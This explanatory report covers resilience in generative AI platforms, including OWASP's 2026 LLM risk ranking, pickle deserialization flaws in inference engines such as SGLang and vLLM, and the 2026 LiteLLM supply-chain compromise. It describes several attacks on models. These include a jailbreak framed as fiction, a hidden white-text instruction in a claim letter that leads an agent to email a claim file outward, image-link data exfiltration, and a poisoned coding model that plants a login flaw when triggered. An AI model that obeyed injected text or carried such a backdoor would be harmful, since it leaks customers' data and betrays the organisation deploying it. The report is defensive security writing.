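# Transparency, explainability and secure coding as ways to build resilience into generative AI platforms

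## What a generative AI platform consists of and how it can fail

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or program code in response to a request. Its core is a model, which consists mostly of weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A generative AI platform consists of the model, the software that serves it, the applications developers build on it and the supply chain behind them, which includes training data, open-source packages and models from other companies. Many organisations now connect these platforms to their mail, files and customer records, so a fault in one part can cause harm well outside the conversation where it occurs.

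Resilience is the ability of a platform to withstand attacks and faults, limit their damage, recover and adapt. Secure coding, transparency and explainability are among the ways engineers pursue it. Secure coding means writing, reviewing and releasing software so that it contains few exploitable flaws. Transparency is disclosure of what a system contains, how its makers built it and what it is running. Explainability is the ability to say why a model produced a particular output. Programmers have practised secure coding for decades. Transparency and explainability entered AI largely through debates about accountability, and their value as defences is less settled because a published design can help attackers as well as defenders, and a false explanation can mislead people who rely on it.

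### The path of one request

Suppose an insurance company gives its staff an AI assistant for handling claims. An employee asks it to summarise the latest letters on a claim and email the customer an update.

The application receives these words first. It combines them with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. A hostile user can attempt a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone refused bomb-making instructions might ask for a scene in a novel where a chemist reads them aloud. A user may also get the model to repeat the system prompt. SC Media reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers to assume that users can discover the system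 prompt and to keep passwords and access tokens out of it.

Next the application fetches the letters. Many platforms do this with retrieval-augmented generation. A program converts each stored document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then finds the documents nearest to the request and pastes their text into the model's input. An attacker at this step need not be a user of the platform. A claimant can write a letter that includes, in white type on a white page, an instruction to forward the whole claim file to an outside address. This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text a model reads so that the model follows them. OWASP uses a wider definition, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports as any input that alters the model's behaviour in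 ways the developer did not intend, including jailbreaks.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent defense. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by the software-security vendor ReversingLabs, points out that instructions and data share a single channel, the context window (the text a model can read at once). Each countermeasure therefore makes a successful injection less likely but does not rule it out.

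The assembled text then goes to a model gateway, a program that routes requests to one or more models, counts usage and often holds the access keys for each provider. An attacker who controls the gateway can read every prompt and run up bills on the company's account. Companies commonly install an open-source gateway, which brings dozens of other packages with it. This exposes them to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a component before the victim installs it. For instance, an attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish an update that copies every key it finds. Third-party models, training data and adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model) are part of the same supply chain.

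The inference engine runs behind the gateway and is the program that loads the weights and computes the answer. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. A large model may need several machines, in which case the engine's processes exchange messages over a network. Anyone who can reach that network can also send messages. If the engine turns the bytes it receives back into program objects, and the format can carry commands, one message may be enough for remote code execution, which means the attacker's program runs on the company's machine. This is an ordinary software flaw that attackers can exploit without manipulating the model's instructions. The machine is still a valuable target because it holds the weights and the prompts of everyone it serves.

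The weights are hard to inspect because no single number has a readable meaning. An attacker with no access to the servers may still influence the weights through poisoning, which means planting harmful material in the model's training data. For example, someone might publish hundreds of web pages recommending a malicious software package, hoping that a developer will collect them for training. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs until a prompt mentions a certain company, and then leave a vulnerability in the login check. Routine tests miss this unless they happen to include the trigger.

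The model's output may be a tool call, which is structured text that names a function, here "send email", and supplies the address and the message. The application reads this text and performs the action with whatever permissions it has. A model that can call tools to carry out a task is an agent. If the hidden order in the letter has worked, the attacker controls the address field. OWASP calls the design fault that makes this dangerous "excessive agency", and Infosecurity Magazine lists its causes as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Agents can also do harm through expense alone. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, as the agent calls the model again, queries outside services and retries failed steps.

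The final step, displaying the answer on the employee's screen, can also leak data. Injected text may cause the model to end its answer with an image link whose web address contains the claimant's bank details. A browser that loads images automatically will send that address to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, which sells application-security tools, lists automatic loading among the risks that OWASP has newly spelled out.

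Some failures involve no attacker. Invicti gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that reports a critical flaw that does not exist, which wastes three hours of an engineer's time. The same error would do more damage if the assistant could also change the live system.

### Resilience, accuracy and prevention

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) definition of resilience predates the current generation of AI platforms and fits them well. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. The approach assumes that the attacker is already inside or will get inside at some point, as Dark Reading's *NIST Cyber Resiliency Framework Extended to Include Critical Infrastructure Controls* states. In Nextgov's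 *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021), Ron Ross of NIST compared the approach to a house with a vault or safe in every room. Burglars may get through the front door, but they leave with little, and the household carries on.

For the insurer, anticipating means designing the platform on the assumption that some letter will contain hidden instructions. To withstand such an attack, the mail tool might accept only the address on the customer's record, so that the attack fails while claims work continues. Recovering could involve cancelling keys and correcting altered records. Adapting means changing the design afterwards so that the next such letter has less effect.

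Accuracy is a different property, which describes how often a model is right on a set of questions, usually ones that nobody chose with hostile intent. An assistant that summarises 99 letters in 100 correctly may still forward a claim file whenever a letter contains a particular sentence, and an attacker will deliberately send such a letter.

Prevention alone is also not enough. If a filter stops 99% of injection attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% for 300 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer. The filter is still worth having because it makes attacks harder and stops careless attackers, but what happens after an attempt succeeds depends on the rest of the platform.

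Long-standing rules of security engineering apply to that remainder. Least privilege gives each component only the access its task needs. A credential that opens one claim for ten minutes is much less useful to a thief than one that opens the whole database permanently. Defence in depth uses several protections so that an attack can still be stopped if one fails. It works best when the protections fail independently. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same attacks, as filters built on similar models may well do.

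The remaining rule is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, proposed it for military ciphers in 1883. After a leak, a key is easier to replace than a whole design. OWASP applies the same rule to language models, advising that a platform's safety should not depend on keeping its system prompt secret, even if the developer prefers to keep it private.

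### What secure coding, transparency and explainability are supposed to add

The case for secure coding is the most direct. Fewer flaws in the gateway, the engine and the tools leave an attacker fewer ways in, and a team with a practised release process can issue repairs faster. NIST's general guidance, the Secure Software Development Framework, groups its practices under preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to AI, where training data and weights need protection as well as program code. NIST intends the extension for model producers, companies that build systems on those models and organisations that acquire the systems, and recommends using it with the general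 framework. Secure coding does not stop a well-written tool from acting on a bad instruction from the model. For example, a mail program with no flaws will still send out a stolen file if the model supplies the wrong address.

Advocates of transparency claim that it helps operators find problems faster. When news breaks of a malicious package, an operator with a complete list of components can check within minutes whether the platform contains it, instead of having to search the platform. Disclosure also lets outside researchers find faults that the developer missed, and lets customers test a supplier's promises against evidence. Kerckhoffs's rule explains why openness need not weaken a well-designed system, but some disclosures can still do harm because certain facts about a model, like a key, need to stay secret.

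The claimed benefit of explainability is that it helps diagnose failures. After the assistant has emailed a claim file to a stranger, the insurer needs to know whether the assistant misread the employee, followed a hidden instruction or acted on a backdoor, because each cause needs a different fix. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues set out NIST's view of a good explanation in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs; its recipients should be able to understand the explanation; the explanation should correctly reflect how the system arrived at the output; and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its answer.

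An explanation can be easy to understand but false, and this is the main difficulty for security. For example, the assistant might say it sent the file because the customer had requested a copy. That explanation is clear, but if it is false, the letter with the hidden order stays in the store and the next employee triggers it again.

Machine-learning researchers commonly use "interpretability" to mean the study of a model's internal computation, while NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) applies the word to the meaning of an output in its context of use. Studying the internal computation offers a possible way to check the model's written account of itself. The hoped-for security benefit is detecting a planted behaviour, or an attack in progress, that the model's answers do not reveal.

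### OWASP's ranking of risks in 2026

A platform can fail in many places, so a company with a limited budget has to decide where to begin. The best-known guide is the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications, and OWASP (2026) released a new edition in early August. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' votes. For this one, according to ReversingLabs, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 records (about 86%) that had enough detail. The votes of hundreds of practitioners count for three quarters of the final ranking, and the incident records count for one quarter. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

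According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), OWASP also arranges the ten risks in three concentric rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Entry point |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Impact |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Amplifier |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Entry point |
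| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Entry point |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) | 10 | Impact |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Impact |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | Amplifier |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Amplifier |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Amplifier |

The vote and the incident record largely agreed on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, and differed more on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone. Misinformation, which covers wrong or unsupported output that people or programs act on, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. The incident record carried a quarter of the weight and helped raise misinformation two places.

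OWASP attributes the scarcity of recorded injections to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to block them and so few successes reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count cannot establish it, because under-reporting would produce the same result. A vulnerability database mostly records flaws in named products, so a claim file leaked by email from one insurer may never appear there, while a chatbot's embarrassing mistake is easy to notice and publicise. The record is therefore better evidence that misinformation does damage than that injection is under control. Prompt injection's top ranking still rests on expert judgement.

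The project's practical advice depends little on the exact order. Its leaders write, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," and recommend building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that this makes engineering sense because a model's behaviour is probabilistic, but the permissions around it can be fixed and exact.

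In the same article, Larry Maccherone, founder of the firm Lumenize, objects that the industry will respond by adding ever more gates and approval steps. He argues that reviewers can inspect an ordinary program before release, but an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather have systems that detect failures quickly, trace their causes and correct themselves, and he thinks agents need more freedom to do so. His point about approval is sound and supports monitoring and diagnosis. It does not count against limits on access, which hold whatever the agent does on a given run. A successful prompt injection could also do much more damage if the agent had wide powers to repair its own platform.

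## An unsafe message format copied from one inference engine to another

Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers found that several popular inference engines passed messages between their processes in a format that can carry commands, over network connections that required no password. An attacker could take control of the engine with a single message, regardless of the model's safety training.

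### Why loading a pickle can run a program

Two processes on different machines cannot share a Python object directly. The sender has to turn the object into bytes, and the receiver has to rebuild it from those bytes, a step called deserialization. Suppose one process sends a request with a prompt and a limit of 500 tokens. In JSON, a text format common on the web, the message contains the words "prompt" and "limit" with their values. The receiver gets text and a number, and a programmer has to write the code that turns them back into a request object.

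Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, spares the programmer this work. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, a pickle contains data and instructions for reconstructing the object, and Python executes the instructions as it loads the data. For the request above, they amount to "find the Request class and call it with this prompt and this limit". Orca Security, a cloud-security company, notes that the format does not restrict which function an instruction may name. An attacker can therefore name the function that passes commands to the operating system, and supply a command. Python runs that command while rebuilding the object, so checking the finished object is too late to stop it.

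Pickle is convenient and fairly safe when a program reads back a file that it wrote itself and nobody else could change. The engines used it on network messages sent with ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives and unpickles a message in one step. The engines' sockets, which are their ends of the network connections, did not authenticate the sender, and some listened on every network address the machine had. Anyone who could reach such a socket could run programs with the engine's privileges.

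Those privileges are considerable. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a different flaw, which let strangers read the memory of servers running Ollama, a widely used program for running models on one's own machines. That memory could contain access keys, system prompts, other users' conversations and, where engineers had connected a coding assistant to the server, the output of the assistant's tools. An attacker who can run code inside an engine can read all of this too, and can try to move on to other machines in the cluster.

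### How the flaw spread

Oligo Security first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. According to The Hacker News' *Meta's Llama Framework Flaw Exposes AI Systems to Remote Code Execution Risks* (2025), Oligo's researchers reported the flaw on 24 September and Meta released a fix on 10 October. One assessor rated its severity 6.3 on the standard ten-point scale, while the security firm Snyk rated it 9.3.

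Oligo Security then searched other engines and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. It named the pattern ShadowMQ. The clearest evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Max Server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. Such borrowing is normal and often open. For example, the project page of SGLang (2026) credits vLLM and five other projects for designs and code.

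The documented copying runs from vLLM to SGLang, and from those two to Max Server. Oligo's researchers first saw the problem in Llama Stack, and The Hacker News calls that flaw the root cause of the others, but no copying from Llama Stack is documented. Programmers at Meta and Nvidia may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

The two explanations call for different precautions. If a flaw spreads by copying, a record of where each file came from will help trace the copies. An ordinary list of installed packages will not help, because a team that runs SGLang may not have vLLM installed and so has no reason to act on a warning about vLLM. If programmers keep making the same mistake independently, somebody has to search every project for the dangerous function. Oligo Security observes that documentation rarely warns about functions like ZeroMQ's, and that AI coding tools repeat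 common examples whether or not they are safe. Python's manual does warn against unpickling untrusted data, but programmers may not realize the warning applies to the ZeroMQ function, because they can call it without typing "pickle".

Oligo's researchers also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many of the others may not belong to vulnerable engines, since ZeroMQ has many other uses. Oligo also has a commercial interest in the threat, because it sells a product that detects such attacks. There is less evidence of actual harm. When Orca Security published its findings in 2026, it knew of no attacks that had exploited the SGLang flaws it reported.

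### What the repairs changed

The developers responded in different ways, and some of their repairs protect much more than others.

| Engine | Repair | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | JSON in place of pickle (October 2024) | Messages with bad values, but no embedded commands |
| Max Server | msgpack in place of pickle (June 2025) | The same |
| TensorRT-LLM | Message authentication (May 2025) | Commands from anyone who holds the secret key |
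| vLLM | New default engine (May 2025) | The original attack, if an operator selects the old engine |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Attacks through the remaining pickle connections |
| Sarathi-Serve | None when the findings appeared | The original attack |

JSON and msgpack, a more compact binary format, can describe only plain values such as numbers, text and lists. If an attacker puts a command in such a message, the receiver reads it as text. Meta and Modular therefore removed the flaw from these connections, regardless of who can reach them. The receiver still has to check the values, since someone could request a billion tokens, and programmers have to write the conversions that pickle did automatically. Orca Security counted more than 20 places where SGLang's code unpickles data, which suggests how much work this could take.

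Nvidia kept pickle and added a message authentication code called HMAC. The sender uses a secret key k to compute a short tag t = HMAC(k, m) from the message m, and sends both m and t. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two differ. It must do this before unpickling, because unpickling would run any command hidden in the message. An attacker can't feasibly produce a valid tag without k, but one who steals the key, or takes over a process that holds it, can again run commands on the other processes. A firewall likewise doesn't stop an attacker who is already behind it. Both measures are quick to apply and worth having, but they leave the dangerous operation in place for an intruder who is already inside, which is the situation resilience planning assumes.

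Whether vLLM is safe from the flaw depends on which engine the operator runs. Oligo Security lists the flaw as fixed because the new default engine is safe, whereas The Hacker News describes it as unfixed but avoided. Operators who go back to the old engine for compatibility are still exposed. Replacing an engine can remove a lot of bad code at once, but only if the developers delete the old one.

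A repair can also change the format and still leave the flaw open. Orca Security analysed a two-part patch for SGLang that Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC wrote in March 2026. One part made the vulnerable process listen only on the machine's internal address, which blocks attacks from other machines. The other part tried to read each message as msgpack and, if that failed, fell back to pickle so that older components would keep working. If an attacker sends a pickle, the msgpack attempt fails and the program unpickles the message as before. Orca's researcher considered the fallback acceptable for a transition as long as the address restriction was in force, but ineffective against remote attackers without it.

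### The same danger in model files

Engines load files as well as messages, and many Python model files are pickles. SC Media's *Google Cloud Vertex AI SDK flaw allowed model hijacking and code execution* describes a flaw that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found in Google's software for uploading models. If a developer did not choose a storage location, the software generated a predictable name for one. An attacker could create that location first, receive the victim's upload and replace the model within about 2.5 seconds. Google's servers then loaded the replacement and ran the attacker's code. Google now checks who owns the location and adds random characters to its name. Like Nvidia's repair, this fix controls who can supply the pickle but leaves the format unchanged.

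Plain data formats remove that route, but the programs that read them can still have flaws. The Ollama attack used GGUF, a common format for model files. The attacker's file declared a block of numbers much larger than the file itself, so the server read past the end of the file's data into adjacent memory. The server wrote the contents of that memory into a new model, which the attacker could then make it upload to an outside address. Ollama is written in Go, which normally prevents such reads, but this function used a package that turns the protection off. The Hacker News reports that the flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. Version 0.17.1 fixed it.

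Alongside a model's numbers, a GGUF file can include a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. According to The Hacker News, SGLang ran these templates without a sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted code), so an attacker could use a malicious model file to take over the server. Developers had already fixed the same kind of flaw in vLLM and the llama_cpp_python package.

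### SGLang's flaws in 2026

SGLang's history shows how a known flaw can return when developers fix it one place at a time. In September 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) recorded unsafe deserialization in the part of SGLang that updates a model's weights. On 5 November, the developers added a broker, a process that passes on requests for image and video generation. It unpickled whatever it received and listened on every network address. The code had a setting for the broker's address but did not use it.

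Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the broker flaw on 4 February 2026 and reported it the same day. He also found a second vulnerable socket in a component that lets SGLang split its work between machines. An ordinary text-only installation was not exposed to either. The maintainers did not reply to him or to CERT/CC, which published the flaws on 12 March. Version 0.5.10 addressed them on 5 April, 60 days after the report.

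Weeks later, in May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) announced three more flaws, found by another group, Antiproof. One was in the socket of the scheduler, the process that decides which request runs next. Antiproof found that outsiders could reach this socket if an operator had set the server to listen on all addresses. Stepansky had treated the scheduler's pickle connections as less urgent because they were internal. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another open pickle socket. By then the maintainers had begun moving the project's messages to msgpack, but the setting that kept pickle in use was still on by default.

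On 30 July CERT/CC published six more flaws, which Apoorv Dayal had reported:

- An attacker could get past a filter on pickled data and run commands through the function that loads adapters.
- An optional component called the dumper allowed an attacker to escape a sandbox and run code.
- When loading weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, SGLang could fall back from a restricted loader to full unpickling.
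- A user could submit an image link that made the server fetch internal addresses or read its own files.
- A page of server information disclosed access keys and details of the server's encryption key file when the operator had set only an administrator key.
- If the operator had set no keys at all, a stranger could have the server send out the model's weights.

### Why a list of forbidden objects failed

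In the first of these flaws, the SafeUnpickler filter used a denylist. It rejected pickles that named certain dangerous functions and accepted everything else. An allowlist accepts only the few types that the program's messages need.

A denylist is safe only if it contains everything on the machine that an attacker could use to cause harm. To check this, a programmer would have to know every dangerous function in Python and in every installed package, including harmless-looking functions that call dangerous ones. Installing or updating a package can add more such functions. An allowlist is safe if it contains nothing an attacker could use to cause harm. A programmer can check this by examining each item on a short list, which does not grow when someone installs a new package.

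Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice than omissions from a denylist. If a programmer leaves a legitimate type off an allowlist, a request fails, somebody complains and the programmer adds it, whereas a dangerous function missing from a denylist causes no visible problem until an attacker finds the gap. Allowlists can still go wrong, for instance if an approved function can do more than its reviewer realised. A data-only format is stricter because its messages cannot name functions at all.

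It is unclear whether the six flaws disclosed in July have been patched. In early August, OSV's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, listed 0.5.15 as the last affected version and recorded no fixed one. SGLang's developers had released 0.5.16 on 25 July, five days before the disclosure, and released 0.5.23 on 30 October. The entry could mean that 0.5.16 closed the denylist gap, or only that nobody had tested later versions. Action1's *CVE-2026-15969*, a page from a company that sells patching software, states that an update resolves all six flaws but names no version. It also labels them "Zero Day", a term for flaws that have no patch yet. As of early December, SGLang's published list of settings omitted the pickle switch; the developers may have removed it or merely left it undocumented. Until the maintainers name a fixed version, operators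 have reason to treat the flaws as unpatched. CERT/CC advises them to keep the service off untrusted networks, disable functions they do not use and turn the pickle setting off.

### Diagnostic output that helps an attacker

SGLang's information page presumably existed to show administrators how a server was configured. Engineers need such output to diagnose faults, but it can expose secrets, and a fix that depends on a secret key fails once such a page displays the key.

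A flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, exposed a memory address, which is a less obvious secret than a key. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory each time it starts, a protection called address space layout randomization. An attacker who can overwrite part of the memory then does not know where anything is, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-22778*, a malformed image caused vLLM to return an error message containing one of these addresses. The attacker could use it to work out the layout and then exploit a second flaw, in the JPEG 2000 decoder that vLLM used, which could write beyond the memory set aside for an image. Together, the two flaws allowed remote code execution.

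The leak is easy to overlook in a code review. Python's standard description of many objects includes their memory address, so a programmer can disclose one by passing on the text of an error. vLLM's developers removed the addresses from error messages in version 0.14.1, so attackers could no longer combine this leak with the decoder's flaw. Operators still had reason to update the decoder, because another leak would make its flaw useful to attackers again. Developers commonly keep errors informative by storing the full text in a log that only engineers can read and giving the user a reference number.

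Attackers can also exploit diagnostic tools. When SGLang crashes, it can save a crash dump of the requests it was handling, and it includes a script that replays them. Orca Security and CERT/CC found that the script unpickled these dumps without checking them. An attacker who could write to the dump folder, or who sent an engineer a file and asked for help with a crash, could run code on the engineer's machine. CERT/CC's demonstration file returned valid data after running its code, so the script carried on and the engineer might have noticed nothing.

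Monitoring the engine's behaviour offers a better chance of noticing an attack. An inference engine rarely needs to start a command shell or a download program, or to contact an unfamiliar address. Orca's researcher recommends alerts for these events and for outside connections to the broker's port. These alerts do not depend on recognising a particular malicious message, but they arrive after the attacker's code has begun to run.

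### A check that disappears in production

Another vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-41523, came from a security check that did not always run. A model's files name its activation function, a simple formula applied to the numbers between its layers, and vLLM loads the function of that name. The developers had written the check on this step as an assertion, a Python statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Programmers use assertions to catch their own mistakes during development, and Python skips them in optimized mode.

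According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could publish a malicious model on Hugging Face and run code on any server that loaded it in Python's optimized mode. The check worked in normal mode, so a developer testing it there would have seen it reject the model. The remedy is to write the check as an ordinary condition that raises an error, which Python executes in both modes, and to run security tests with the same settings as the live system. vLLM 0.22.0 fixed the flaw. Several Red Hat products that include vLLM also needed updates, and Red Hat customers might not have known that the vLLM warning applied to them.

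### What open source contributed

Open code helped ShadowMQ spread, since developers could copy another project's working communication layer, including its flaw. It also let outsiders find the copies. Oligo's researchers could follow a comment in one project to a file in another, and people with no connection to SGLang found most of its reported flaws. Attackers can read the same code, and a working exploit for the 2025 weight-update flaw was already public when GitLab recorded the flaw. These cases cannot show whether closed engines have fewer such flaws, because outsiders cannot search their code in the same way.

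Access to the source code also let operators make the broker listen only on the internal address, as CERT/CC's patch did, without waiting for the maintainers. This requires staff who can change and test an inference engine, and many companies that use one have no such staff.

Openness therefore worked well for finding the flaws, but repairing them depended on the maintainers. Meta took 16 days to fix Llama Stack. SGLang's developers could ship changes quickly, publishing a new version about every two weeks through the summer and autumn of 2026, but CERT/CC could not get a reply from them before its disclosures in March, May or July. A company choosing an engine can look up how a project has handled earlier security reports. That record may be more informative than the number of flaws found, which also rises when more people look for them.

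## The malicious LiteLLM releases and how software releases can be verified

LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway from BerriAI that translates requests into each model provider's format, so developers can call more than 100 models in the same way. Twice in 2026, attackers published versions of it that stole passwords and keys from the machines they were installed on. Neither attack depended on a programming error in the gateway, so the kind of safer code that would have protected SGLang would not have helped. Users had no way to tell whether a package was the one its developers had meant to release.

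Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) reports that an intruder on a LiteLLM server can reach the administrator's master key and the database password, as well as the provider keys that make any gateway a good target. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but the secret that decrypts them is on the same machine. After the second attack, the thieves took only about four and a half hours to begin testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials could run, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

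### From a security scanner to the gateway

The March attack began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua had disclosed a break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke the old ones all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports Aqua's explanation that the attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, could have used a still-valid token to read the new credentials. On 19 March they released a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered the Trivy action, a ready-made step that projects add to their automated builds. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that they redirected 76 of the action's 77 version tags to malicious code.

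LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated sequence that tests, scans and publishes each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three causes of the malicious releases.

- The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so it fetched the malicious one.
- All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed.
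- Those secrets were long-lived. They included a token for uploading packages to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software, and the token still worked after the build had ended.

Pinning the scanner version or using a separate environment would have prevented this sequence of events. An expiring token would have helped too, unless the attackers had used it during the build.

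With the token, the attackers could upload releases without changing LiteLLM's source code. According to the security company Integrity360, they uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both contained malware that collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address the attackers had registered to look like LiteLLM's own. The malware then installed a background service that kept downloading more programs. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran only when an application used the gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM.

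The startup file exposed the attack by making machines run out of memory. The malware launched a second Python process, which read the startup file and launched a third, and so on. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, traced his computer's freeze to the package at 11:48. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes the runaway copying as an accident, so a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for much longer. At 12:44 the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with automated comments and used a hijacked maintainer account to close it as "not planned". By then users were also reporting the package to PyPI, which received 13 reports.

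According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the packages were quarantined 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but that cannot be the full period because McMahon found the malware 69 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI ran the quarantine.

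### Counting the victims

PyPI used the more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. During the 152-minute attack, the malicious versions were downloaded about 780 times a minute. Users who had pinned an older version would not have received them, so the unpinned share of installs was about 780 ÷ 1,700, or 46%. The two ends of the weekly range give 39% and 53%, which PyPI rounds to 40–50%.

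The estimate assumes that traffic during the attack matched the weekly average. But 24 March was a Tuesday, and if build servers are busier on working days, normal traffic that day would have been above the average and the unpinned share lower than the estimate. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of victims, because one build server may install the same package many times a day.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed an archive of the stolen data. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the archive held 433,909 files, tied to 2,488 business domains. CloudSEK estimated that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure is probably a count of files, because it nearly matches the number of files in the archive. CloudSEK describes its figures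 as a reconstruction that needs independent checking, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). A third analysis, by StepSecurity, found 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations, according to Corgea (2026).

Headlines misleadingly attributed all of this to LiteLLM. SOCRadar (2026) found that 95% of the affected organisations were already in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Most must have lost secrets earlier in the campaign, which began with Trivy, though some may have lost more on 24 March.

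### Pinning versions and waiting for new ones

The simplest protection is pinning, which means specifying the exact version to install. A strong pin also includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the file. The installer computes the hash of the downloaded file and rejects the file if it doesn't match the pinned hash. Hash pins would have blocked the March attack at two points, keeping the altered Trivy out of LiteLLM's pipeline and the malicious LiteLLM out of its users' systems. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a packaged copy of the program and everything it needs to run) pinned its dependencies, and its users were not affected.

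A version number alone gives weaker protection than a hash. When the attackers redirected the tags of the Trivy action, projects that requested an old release by its tag received the new malicious code. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a command many programmers use to record their dependencies, saves names and versions but no hashes. Pins also need to cover indirect dependencies, because several popular frameworks for building AI applications, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, can bring in LiteLLM without the developer asking for it.

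Developers eventually have to update a pinned version, and may do so on the morning of an attack. A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, reduces this risk by making the installer ignore any version younger than, for example, three days. This would have protected users from both malicious LiteLLM releases, since each was on PyPI for less than three hours. It would have protected them less reliably from the altered Trivy action, because a redirected tag can look like an old release. Waiting also relies on somebody else finding the malware first. McMahon found it because he had installed the new version within about an hour. If everyone waited, detection would fall to researchers who scan new packages. Malware that stayed inactive for a week could also go undetected through a three-day delay.

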